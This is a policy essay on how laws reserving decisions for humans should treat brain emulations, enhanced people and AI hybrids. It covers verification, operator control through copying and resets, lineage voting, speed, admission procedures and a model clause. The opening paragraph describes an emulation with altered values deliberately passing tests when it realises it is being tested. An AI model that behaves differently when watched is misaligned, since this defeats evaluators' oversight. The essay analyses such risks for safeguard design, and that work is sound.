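An emulation with altered values could also pass the test deliberately. It would remember how the official used to decide, so if it realised it was being tested, it could answer the same way. Testing it on more files would not reliably expose this, which is the main reason to examine the emulation's internal workings.

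The Carboncopies Foundation wants emulations to be judged mainly by whether their internal activity corresponds to the original brain's, and much less by how well they perform tasks. Assessors would check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms, whether it moves between states such as rest and alertness in the same way, and whether it has the memories of one particular individual. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a model should predict recordings its builders did not use, and should respond to stimulation of particular neurons as the brain did.

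These tests work best in small animals. In people, a fine probe inserted during surgery can follow up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Many different settings of a model could match so little data. For example, after training, Lu and colleagues' model rated how emotional pictures were, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.66, even though it didn't contain any actual person's wiring.

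An emulation's values might also differ from those of the official it was copied from. Most current brain maps show which neurons connect but give few details of the chemistry, and most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons and influence mood and motivation. An emulation with accurate wiring but inaccurate chemistry might remember every case yet be less patient or more fearful than the official was.

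Private memories could provide a further check. Before the scan, the official could tell a notary about fifty small events that appear in no document. The notary would later ask the emulation about these and fifty invented events. A language model trained on documents would have to guess. An emulation should recall many of the real events and seldom claim to remember the invented ones. Passing this test would be good evidence that the scan had captured memory, though not that it had preserved the official's sense of fairness.

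For now, an assessor could not certify any human emulation as accurate. The most promising approach is to certify the method first, by testing it on animals whose brains researchers can record in full. If the same scanning and modelling process repeatedly produced accurate emulations of those animals, there would be some reason to trust it for humans, whose brains researchers cannot fully record.

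### Is it free?

An accurate emulation can still be under someone else's control. Whoever runs the emulation's computer could pause it, edit it, return it to an earlier state, or run many copies and keep the one they liked. A government can threaten or bribe a human judge, but it cannot return the judge to an earlier state or choose among copies.

Shulman explains why even operators without bad intentions would want these powers. People work much better at some moments than at others, so an operator could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The operator could also train thousands of copies in different ways and use the most productive one as the template for the next generation.

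The same method can produce loyalty. An operator could put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software, and keep those with the motives it wanted. Later experiences might change a copy's values, so the operator would replace it with the saved version after a short time. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He warns that copies of a saved version, all with the same loyalties, could staff a whole bureaucracy, army and police force.

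Selection is especially hard to detect because it need not alter anything. Suppose the emulated official is unsure about a file and would stop the payment 10% of the time, depending on its mood and which document it reads first. An operator who wants the payment stopped could run 20 copies with the documents in different orders, which gives an 88% chance that at least one copy stops it. The operator could then keep that copy and delete the rest. In substance, the operator would have made the decision, even though the surviving official sincerely believes in it and gives honest reasons, and the log contains no sign of interference.

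The economist Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would come to dominate. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups and that even identical values don't guarantee good coordination. He adds that short-lived copies of a single version would adapt poorly to different jobs, and that there might be no easy way to merge what they learned. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits. An emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives, including when those lives would end, before the copies existed.

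Hanson may well be right about whole societies, but a drafter has to worry about much smaller groups. He accepts that all the workers in one kind of job might be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and one such group could fill every post in a benefits agency. His contracts also do little to protect a decider's independence. An operator could copy only emulations that agree to be deleted on demand, and an official who had agreed to this would find it hard to refuse the operator anything.

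The law already protects human judges from milder pressure than an emulated judge could face. The US Constitution, for example, forbids cutting federal judges' pay while they hold office. An emulated judge would need guaranteed computing time for its whole term, on a computer run by someone with no stake in its cases. Changing its software should require the consent of several independent bodies and, except in an emergency, of the emulation itself.

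The rule should also say which run counts. The agency could register a single copy for each case before that copy sees any evidence, and treat its first completed decision as final unless someone appeals. A cryptographic fingerprint of the emulation's state, taken whenever it stops and starts, would reveal edits made while it was stopped. Inspectors would also need to control where the emulation's data can go, because the fingerprint would not reveal a secret second copy on another machine.

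Resetting an emulated official to a saved version could repair damage or undo the effect of a bribe, but it could also erase what the official had learned from a month of hearings, including a growing doubt about the agency's policy. The operator should therefore have to give an outside body a reason before each reset, and a change in the official's opinion should never be a sufficient reason.

### How many deciders is it?

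Suppose a town has 1,000 biological voters and one emulated voter. If each copy of the emulation gets its own vote, 1,001 copies can outvote all the biological voters. If all the copies share the original's vote, they have 1 of the town's 1,001 votes, however many copies there are.

| Copies | Share of votes by head | Share of votes by lineage | Each copy's vote under lineage counting |
|---|---|---|---|
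| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 1/100 |
| 1,001 | 50.02% | 0.1% | 1/1,001 |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 0.1% | 1/10,000 |

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest a rule of this kind in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They argue that if people could duplicate themselves at will, we would probably change our constitutions so that no side could win by paying for the most "voting-clones", perhaps by making people share their voting power with their duplicates. If that would be fair to humans, they argue, a similar rule may be fair to digital minds. A good test for any restriction on emulations is whether it would be fair to humans who could copy themselves, because this separates worries about copying from dislike of software.

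Lineage also matters when several deciders check one another. If three independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. A majority of three fresh copies of one reviewer may be right only 90% of the time, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Where a rule requires two people or a panel, copies from one lineage should count as one member.

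Counting by lineage becomes unfair as copies grow apart. Suppose two copies separate at 30. One spends forty years as a nurse in Leeds, the other as a trader in Singapore, and by 70 they disagree about nearly everything. Counting by lineage would still give each of them half a vote. Identical twins also come from a single embryo, and nobody thinks they should share a vote.

The town could let each copy earn its own vote over time, say by 2% a year. But a lineage that made 1,001 copies would have about 200 votes after ten years and, after fifty, the majority that the rule was meant to prevent. If the law measured the fifty years by the copies' own experience, a lineage running at 100 times human speed could reach that majority in six months. So the town would also have to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits, quotas and deposits to support the new minds.

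Mergers cause the opposite problem. If emulations from fifty lineages combined into one mind, that mind could claim fifty votes for a single set of opinions. A rich lineage might absorb others to gain their votes. Giving the merged mind one vote would prevent this, but each member would then give up most of a vote by merging. That seems acceptable if the members knew this and chose freely to merge.

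A shared vote also works badly when a scan is stolen. Suppose a woman survives being scanned, and someone steals the data and runs 99 copies. If she and the copies shared one vote, she would lose 99% of her vote to copies she never wanted. The rule should therefore protect the biological original from copies made without consent. The copies did not consent to the theft either, so they might reasonably ask for some representation of their own.

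These difficulties are much worse for voting than for reserved decisions. A town that gives a nurse half a vote denies her something she may be owed, whereas an agency that keeps two members of one lineage off the same panel only has to find another panellist. For reserved decisions, a drafter can therefore count by lineage permanently, however far the copies have diverged.

### Speed

Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could eventually run thousands of times faster than people, or more. At only 100 times human speed, an emulation given a week to review a case would have about two subjective years. It could read every document in a complicated appeal several times and reconsider its first impression after what felt like months. If the rule reserving a decision for humans is meant to secure careful decisions, this extra time counts in the emulation's favour.

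An emulation running 100 times as fast as a human would be harder for everyone else to deal with. A one-hour hearing would last about four days for the emulation, so it would have to slow down to listen to a claimant. If its supervisors went home for a weekend, it would experience 200 days without them, long enough for its views to change. It could also do the work of 100 officials, so a rule that relied on human slowness to restrain the state would no longer do so.

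A drafter can keep most of the benefit by limiting an emulated official's output but not its thinking time. The rule might allow the official to decide no more files in a calendar week than a careful person could, and require it to run at human speed during hearings. Terms of office and deadlines for outside review should account for both calendar time and the time the official experiences, since at this speed it would experience a century during a one-year appointment.

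### Whom to scan first

The first emulations could matter a great deal because later ones may be copies of them. Shulman recommends carefully selecting, testing and training early emulations for benevolence before competition shapes their character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes a related hope that emulations could greatly increase the amount of trusted human thinking available as more advanced AI arrives.

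Without intervention, the people chosen for emulation would probably be an unusual group. A destructive scan would appeal mostly to people who are dying or who believe they would survive it. Employers would prefer productive workers who didn't mind being deleted. Shulman expects the best candidates to combine productivity with suitable values and views about identity. Someone who doesn't mind being deleted every evening might be an excellent programmer but a poor judge of how much a claimant fears losing a home.

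A benefits agency should not rely only on copies of its best official, because even an outstanding official has blind spots, and the copies would bring them to every case in the country. If the agency allowed no lineage (the copies of one person) to hold more than 5% of its posts, it would need at least 20 lineages, preferably from people with different backgrounds and political opinions. A public body could choose these people from volunteers, partly by lot, and publish the tests it used. If only two or three lineages are available, emulations should at most advise.

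### The case for including emulations

Suppose a woman of 58 has a fatal disease, and her only chance of continuing is to have her brain scanned and emulated. She wakes remembering her wedding, her mortgage and a promise to look after her brother, which she means to keep. She still wants the town to save its hospital, for the reasons she gave at public meetings for twenty years. Her brother talks with her and has no doubt who she is. When she asks for a ballot paper, an official refuses on the grounds that she is software.

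If the psychological view of identity is right, the town has taken away a citizen's vote because she changed what her mind runs on. She has committed no crime, her judgement is no worse, she still has her old obligations, and the town's decisions still affect the people and places she cares about. Shulman and Bostrom state the principle behind her complaint, that two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. A parallel principle rules out discrimination based on how a being came into existence. Digital minds may differ from people in ways that justify different treatment, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that this justification does not apply to minds very similar to ours, such as whole brain emulations. They also warn that people once used similar arguments for special privilege to defend the oppression of many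 human groups.

Besides the moral argument, there is a practical argument for letting emulations make decisions reserved for humans. If AI systems act too quickly for biological people to follow, emulations might be the only overseers with human values who could keep up. A rule that excluded them could formally remain in force while AI systems made every important decision.

Shulman and Bostrom's principle applies only if the emulation functions as the woman did and has the same experience, and nobody can yet verify either condition. The scan could have damaged her values, and a company that can edit her could make her ballot express the company's wishes. Equal moral status also doesn't give anyone a right to hold power over others, as the case of enhanced people shows.

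Still, a mistake about who may vote does different harm from a mistake about who may hold office. With lineage counting and a limit on copying, wrongly giving the woman a ballot adds one bad vote in 1,001, while wrongly refusing it could deny a person the vote for as long as she exists. A community unsure about her therefore has good reason to let her go on voting, provided that nobody else controls her computer. A mistake about an emulated judge or benefits official would affect thousands of strangers, so an emulation should have to pass the tests of accuracy and independence before taking such a post, through whatever admission procedure the law provides.

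## Writing a definition that can widen without losing its force

For as long as the rule lasts, an admission procedure must admit deciders that serve the rule's purpose and refuse those that do not. The argument over widening the definition is largely about whether any procedure can keep doing both.

### What widening could gain

In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain–computer interfaces dated 2 October, Pugnet (2026) argues that AI is improving faster than people's ability to direct it, partly because they still direct it through keyboards and screens. Pugnet calls this the bandwidth problem and describes two responses. Alignment-by-control constrains AI from outside, as a human-decision rule does, while alignment-by-integration connects human values and intentions directly to the machine. Pugnet expects control to work for a few more years but thinks only integration will last.

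If that is right, a rule limited to unaided people would reserve decisions for the people least able to follow them. Suppose a safety officer must approve every change that an AI system makes to a power grid, and the system proposes 4,000 changes a day. In an eight-hour shift, the officer has about 7 seconds for each. If the officer could take in and weigh information ten times as fast, a person would still make each decision, but would have the equivalent of 72 seconds for it, which might be enough to notice the one change that makes no sense.

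This supports admitting enhanced people more than it supports close integration with AI. A faster connection improves a decision only if a slow connection was limiting it. An official who can absorb a file in a minute still doesn't know whether the claimant is telling the truth. A fast connection can also carry influence into the brain as easily as it carries intentions out, so it would be hardest to tell whether a decision was the person's own for the deciders Pugnet most wants.

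### What widening could lose

Opponents of widening the definition worry that each admission makes the next one easier, and American corporations offer a precedent. According to Ehrett, business corporations had only the powers written in their charters when the country was founded. Courts gradually gave them more rights, and in Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission (2010) the Supreme Court extended those rights to free speech. In 2024, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide after using Character.AI's chatbots sued the company. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source, and cited corporations as an example of nonhuman speakers. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but the lawyers could make the argument only because courts had already accepted corporations as speakers.

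The same history also includes limits. No American court has let a corporation sit on a jury. Ehrett describes how New York courts refused to treat two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, as legal persons, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Each admission is easier when judges can reason from an earlier one, but a statute can bar them from doing so.

Voting raises a separate problem, because newly admitted voters may help decide who is admitted next. Suppose a town has 1,000 original voters, of whom 450 would admit edited emulations and 550 would not. The town has since given the vote to 150 unedited emulations. If they all support admitting edited ones, the proposal passes by 600 votes to 550, although none of the original voters has changed their mind. Earlier extensions of the vote had similar effects, and few people think women should have been kept out of later debates about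 who could vote. The problem is easier to avoid for reserved decisions, since an emulation can be allowed to decide benefits claims without having a say in who else may decide them.

Developers would have their own reasons to want admissions. Ehrett expects that if AI systems became legal persons, the companies whose hardware they run on would speak for them in politics and might escape liability for harm the systems cause. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) opposes early bans but shares the worry about companies copying their systems to gain votes. A company that sold emulated officials would gain a market with every admission, and would probably pay for much of the research in favour of admission.

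Some of the danger exists even if the definition of "human" is never widened. Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue in *Cyborg Takeover* that people closely integrated with AI systems will probably become dangerous before AI systems do on their own, and that safeguards built for AI alone do not cover them. Their example is the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November. This surprised them, because OpenAI had a professional mathematics team and a model that mathematicians generally thought stronger. They label the essay "paranoid speculation", and proving a theorem is very different from seizing power. But a person working this closely with an AI already satisfies any rule that requires only a natural person, so a drafter who defines "human" carefully but neglects who authored the decision will miss this danger.

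### Asimov's loophole

Isaac Asimov's short story *…That Thou Art Mindful of Him* (1974) is an early expression of the worry about widening the definition. Built-in laws forbid the robots in his fiction to harm a human being and require them to obey human orders unless obeying would cause such harm. The manufacturer wants to sell robots on Earth, where a child or a criminal might give them orders, so it asks a new robot model to work out whose orders deserve obedience.

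*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), which treats the stories as thought experiments in engineering, describes the robots' reasoning. The robots conclude that they must obey a human who is fit "by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order, and that they should "disregard shape and form" in comparing humans. One robot then recognises its companion as human and "more fit than the others". By this reasoning, the robots themselves are the humans they must obey, and they have broken no law.

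Preferring the fittest person is a capacity test, and ignoring shape resembles the principle that a mind's material should not affect its moral status. Both principles are attractive, but together they fail because neither specifies who is in the group being compared, and because the candidates are also the judges. A drafter can close the loophole by defining a core group without reference to ability and by giving the decision on new members to someone other than the candidates.

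Clarke also describes a later Asimov novel about the opposite danger, in which robots realise that their designers might define "human" however they choose, and that a narrow definition could lead to mass killing. The robots decide to count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human. A rule that reserves decisions for humans likewise needs to guarantee that nobody can define existing people out of it, but this leaves open whether the definition may also include others.

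### Drift through small steps

Asimov's robots counted themselves as human in one step, but a rule could have the same result through a series of small steps. Suppose an authority admits any new kind of mind that is at least 95% similar to a kind it has already admitted. If similarity multiplies across steps, similarity to the original humans could fall to 0.95 to the power *n* by step *n*.

| Step | Similarity to the previous kind | Similarity to the original humans | Result with a fixed floor of 80% |
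|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95.0% | Admitted |
| 4 | 95% | 81.5% | Admitted |
| 5 | 95% | 77.4% | Refused |
| 14 | 95% | 48.8% | Never reached |

Each step looks equally modest, but the fourteenth mind is less than half similar to the people the rule began with. Requiring at least 80% similarity to the original humans stops the process after four steps. Requiring closer matches between neighbours only delays the drift. If each mind is 99% similar to the one before it, similarity to the original humans still falls below half at the sixty-ninth step.

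In the model, every newcomer uses its full allowance of difference and no change cancels an earlier one. In practice, some changes might cancel earlier ones, which would keep the chain closer to its start. The chain could also move away faster. If similarity behaved like a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers vary together, two steps of 95% similarity could leave only 80.5% similarity to the start, and five could leave none.

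No such measure of similarity exists, and it is hard to see how one could, because it would have to combine memory, values, speed, bodily feeling and internal workings into a single number. Whoever set the weights would decide the result. Suppose an emulation scores 98% for the organisation of its thinking and 60% for its exposure to human hardships. With equal weights it scores 79% and falls below the floor. If organisation counts for four-fifths of the total, it scores about 90% and passes. The measure would also give absurd results for ordinary people, since a judge of fifty may have little in common with the same person at five.

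A drafter can still use the idea behind the floor without setting a number. The rule can require the authority to compare every candidate with natural persons and forbid it to rely on the candidate's resemblance to someone admitted earlier. If the rule refers to natural persons living at the time of the comparison, rather than those living in 2026, the standard will change as people do.

### Bans on AI personhood

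Many American legislators want to prevent AI from gaining legal personhood. AI Frontiers counts bills to exclude it in 12 states since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Tennessee House GOP justified that state's bill by citing robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing that AI can neither be a person nor be used to avoid criminal liability.

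AI Frontiers argues that such bans are premature. Some legal status might help courts hold autonomous systems to account, since a system with goals and assets would have something to lose. For example, the threat of a court cutting off its computing power might deter a system from breaking the law, even if it felt nothing. Researchers have not tested whether such incentives would work, and laws are hard to repeal. AI Frontiers therefore prefers narrow measures, such as a ban on voting by AI systems.

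This is a good argument against settling every question about AI's legal status at once, but not against human-decision rules, which are the kind of narrow measure AI Frontiers recommends. They can reserve a post for people without declaring that machines will never own property or feel pain. They also avoid a problem Ehrett finds in Ohio's bill, which calls AI systems "nonsentient". Ehrett supports the bill's aim but notes that no legislature has felt the need to declare that hammers are not persons, so making such a declaration about AI suggests that the question is open.

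California's Assembly Bill 2148, which the governor signed on 30 June, defines public school employees and contractors as natural persons for the purposes of the state's education code, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026). The original bill would also have stopped schools and colleges from relying on AI-generated information in employment decisions, as Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports. Legislators dropped this restriction because of concerns about how it would work in practice. The remaining rule is easy to check because it covers only status, not authorship, so a head teacher who dismisses whomever the software names still meets the definition.

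### Comparing the drafting choices

| Drafting choice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed species rule | Software qualifying under any description | Excludes every emulation, however accurate and independent, until the law changes |
| Capacity test | Exclusion of able minds because of their material | Puts less able people at risk and could admit AI systems |
| Closed list with an admission procedure | Admission by argument or by a court's analogy | Depends on an honest and competent admitting body |
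| Rights kept separate from decision-making authority | A claim to protection turning into a claim to power | Can leave a group with duties and no share in government |
| Mixed panels that need an unmodified member's consent | New kinds of mind outvoting ordinary people | Lets one person block sound decisions, and "unmodified" is hard to define |
| Expiry with review | Mistaken admissions becoming permanent | Brings repeated lobbying and uncertainty for those admitted |

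The capacity test is the least suitable for this purpose. The lawyers for Kiko and Tommy cited abilities such as self-awareness, planning and communication, and Ehrett points out that language models appear to have many of these. Ehrett also fears that tying personhood to intelligence would make it a matter of degree and harden attitudes towards people with intellectual disabilities. That prediction is hard to check, but a drafter who can protect all existing people by naming them as a group has no reason to make their status depend on passing a test.

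Keeping rights separate from authority has much smaller drawbacks. AI Frontiers distinguishes a limited legal status that imposes duties, protection for an AI system's welfare, and political rights such as voting. A legislature could ban cruelty to emulations without letting them judge anyone, and could make an AI system pay damages without giving it a vote. The statute should provide that status under one law is no evidence of status under another, because lawyers will otherwise use one to argue for the other, as Character.AI's lawyers did. Making the separation permanent would be unjust to any beings that turn out to be persons, so there is a reason to review it.

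One possible safeguard is a mixed panel, in which two emulations and one unmodified person hear a case and no ruling takes effect unless the unmodified person agrees. If that person wrongly objects to 10% of sound rulings, the veto blocks 100 of every 1,000 sound rulings. The panel's rulings would also need reasons that an ordinary person can check, as an enhanced judge's do, or the unmodified member may agree with everything. Requiring an "unmodified" member might exclude someone with a hearing implant, and would certainly exclude the paralysed official who works through a BCI. It is better to require a natural person who reaches a view before seeing anyone else's.

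Alexander and Simon want laws on AI personhood to require periodic review, the usual answer to uncertainty about the future. They compare Ohio's bill to a permanent speed limit of 10 miles per hour written in the age of carts. They contrast the bill with the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law on brain death for American states, which they describe as full of scientific indicators and frequently updated.

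Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which dates from the early 1980s, people are dead when their circulation and breathing, or all the functions of their entire brain, have irreversibly stopped. The Act leaves the method of checking to "accepted medical standards". In 2023 a committee trying to rewrite the Act paused its work without agreement, but medical societies still issued new guidance on the tests that year. A rule that reserves decisions for humans could likewise put the lasting concept in the statute and leave the tests for accuracy and independence to a body that can revise them.

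The comparison with death is limited because companies would design emulations to pass the admission tests, while nobody designs patients to pass the tests for death. Even without that risk, American law generally bars the doctor who declares a death from helping to remove the organs. Suppliers of emulations should likewise have no role in admission tests.

An admission should end unless the legislature renews it, because a review without consequences is easy to postpone. The people who want it renewed must then make their case again with new evidence. Only admissions should expire, because if the whole rule lapsed while the legislature was busy, no decision would be reserved for humans. An emulated judge whose authority ends next year may hesitate to rule against the government. The law can reduce that pressure by renewing or ending admission for the whole class rather than for individual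 judges, and by letting those in post finish their cases. Five years is a reasonable period, with an earlier review if something goes badly wrong, such as an operator secretly editing its emulations.

### How hybrid deciders can freeze the law

A wide definition that admits hybrids can freeze the law, as a narrow one can. Crootof (2019) shows this in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, which studies courts where human judges and AI systems share the work. When engineers turn rules and procedures into software, those rules become harder to change, because changing them takes money, expertise and the cooperation of the people who run the system.

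The software also settles questions that the written law left open. Crootof describes an experiment in which groups of programmers automated New York speed limits. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued about 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. Once one version is running, drivers and judges may forget that anyone chose it.

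Systems that learn from past cases also delay legal change, because they repeat old patterns. Human judges meet new people, change their minds, retire and die, so the law's assumptions change with them. Crootof doubts that the human in a human–AI hybrid will keep those assumptions changing. Designers usually reserve the human override for exceptional cases, but a change in social attitudes can make ordinary results look unfair. Judges who have used the system for years may also have stopped noticing its assumptions.

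Emulations could have the same effect. If an agency restores its emulated officials every morning from a copy saved in 2050, they will still be deciding claims in 2080 with the attitudes of 2050. Even emulations that keep learning would never have to retire. Crootof calls for regular retraining, planned obsolescence and a budget for both, and cites Eugene Volokh's proposal to replace AI judges every three years. A fixed term for every emulated decider would serve the same purpose.

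This concern is partly out of date, because Crootof wrote before language models could follow new written instructions, and an agency can now change what such a system is told in an afternoon. But the supplier may still control the update, and Crootof's question about who decides what to lock in still applies. A legislature may even want to lock some things in. Crootof compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast so that he could not act on a later temptation. The guarantee that no living person can lose human status is a good candidate for locking in.

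Software can also keep enforcing an old definition of "human" after the law has changed. If an agency's log-in system requires a fingerprint and a live face scan, a paralysed official may be unable to use it, and an emulation that parliament has allowed to decide certainly couldn't. The system's designers would then have more influence than parliament over who decides. The law should require such systems to follow its own list of deciders and should provide funding to change them.

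### A model clause

The following clause combines a fixed core, a narrow route for admission and an expiry date. The drafter fills in the words in brackets.

1. Only a natural person may make [the decision]. The purpose of this rule is [purpose].
2. A natural person is a living human being. No drug, genetic change, implant or prosthesis alters that status, and no review may remove it. Software, including a whole brain emulation, is not a natural person.
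3. A person makes a decision only if they understand the choice, are free to choose otherwise and deliberately confirm the result. A system that recommends outcomes, and that someone else trains or updates, is not part of the person. The agency must regularly test whether its deciders reject bad advice.
4. The legislature may admit a whole brain emulation to a listed type of decision after an independent panel publishes its findings. The panel must decide whether the emulation serves the purpose in paragraph 1 by comparing it with natural persons, never with an earlier admission. Admission covers only the version that the panel examined. No emulation, and nobody who would profit from the admission, may sit on the panel.
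5. An admitted emulation's decision takes effect only if a natural person, who has first reached a view alone, agrees with it. All copies from one lineage count as one decider.
6. An admission ends after five years unless the legislature renews it following a new review. Admission neither grants nor removes any other right.

The woman with the memory implant qualifies under paragraph 2. Her case becomes doubtful only if a software update lets the implant suggest what to do with a file. Paragraph 3 would treat the suggestion as outside advice, but she might not be able to tell it from her own memories, and the agency would have to ask the supplier.

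The man with half his brain replaced by prostheses qualifies too. The clause's effect is much less clear if surgeons replace the rest. Read literally, paragraph 2 keeps him a natural person, although an emulation with exactly the same organisation would need admission. But a court might decide he was no longer "living". A company could also sell gradual replacement as a way to avoid paragraph 4. The drafter could require admission once no living brain tissue remains, but the man might then lose his job because of his last operation.

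Under the clause, the benefits official whose copilot moves the cursor is a natural person, but an approval that the copilot completed counts only if the official then deliberately confirmed it. The agency should not accept a confirmation that the same copilot helped with.

The most common case, and the one the clause handles worst, is a reviewer who agrees with nearly all of her AI assistant's recommendations. She understands the choice, could refuse and presses the button herself. The tests in paragraph 3 may show that she misses most bad advice, but the clause sets no pass mark. Unless regulations set one, an agency could run the tests, get poor results and carry on as before.

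The retired official's emulation cannot take the post until the legislature admits it. Suppose it is admitted and hears claims for three years. It will have learned from them, as any official would, and will no longer be quite the version that the panel examined. The clause doesn't specify when ordinary learning becomes a new version. A sensible reading would allow changes that come from the emulation's own experience and forbid edits by its operator, but the two could be hard to tell apart if the operator chose what the emulation experienced. Paragraph 5 also causes delay, because an emulation that thinks 100 times as fast as a person must still wait for a person to agree.

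The AI system trained on an official's letters and past decisions is software, and paragraph 4 provides no way to include it. Its supplier's best argument would be that it is an emulation. The panel could easily reject that claim if the system had learned only from documents. Rejecting it would be harder if the supplier had added recordings of the official's brain activity or attached a language model to a partial scan. The clause does not define "whole brain emulation", so the panel would have to decide how much of the system's thinking came from the brain and how much from the model that filled the gaps.
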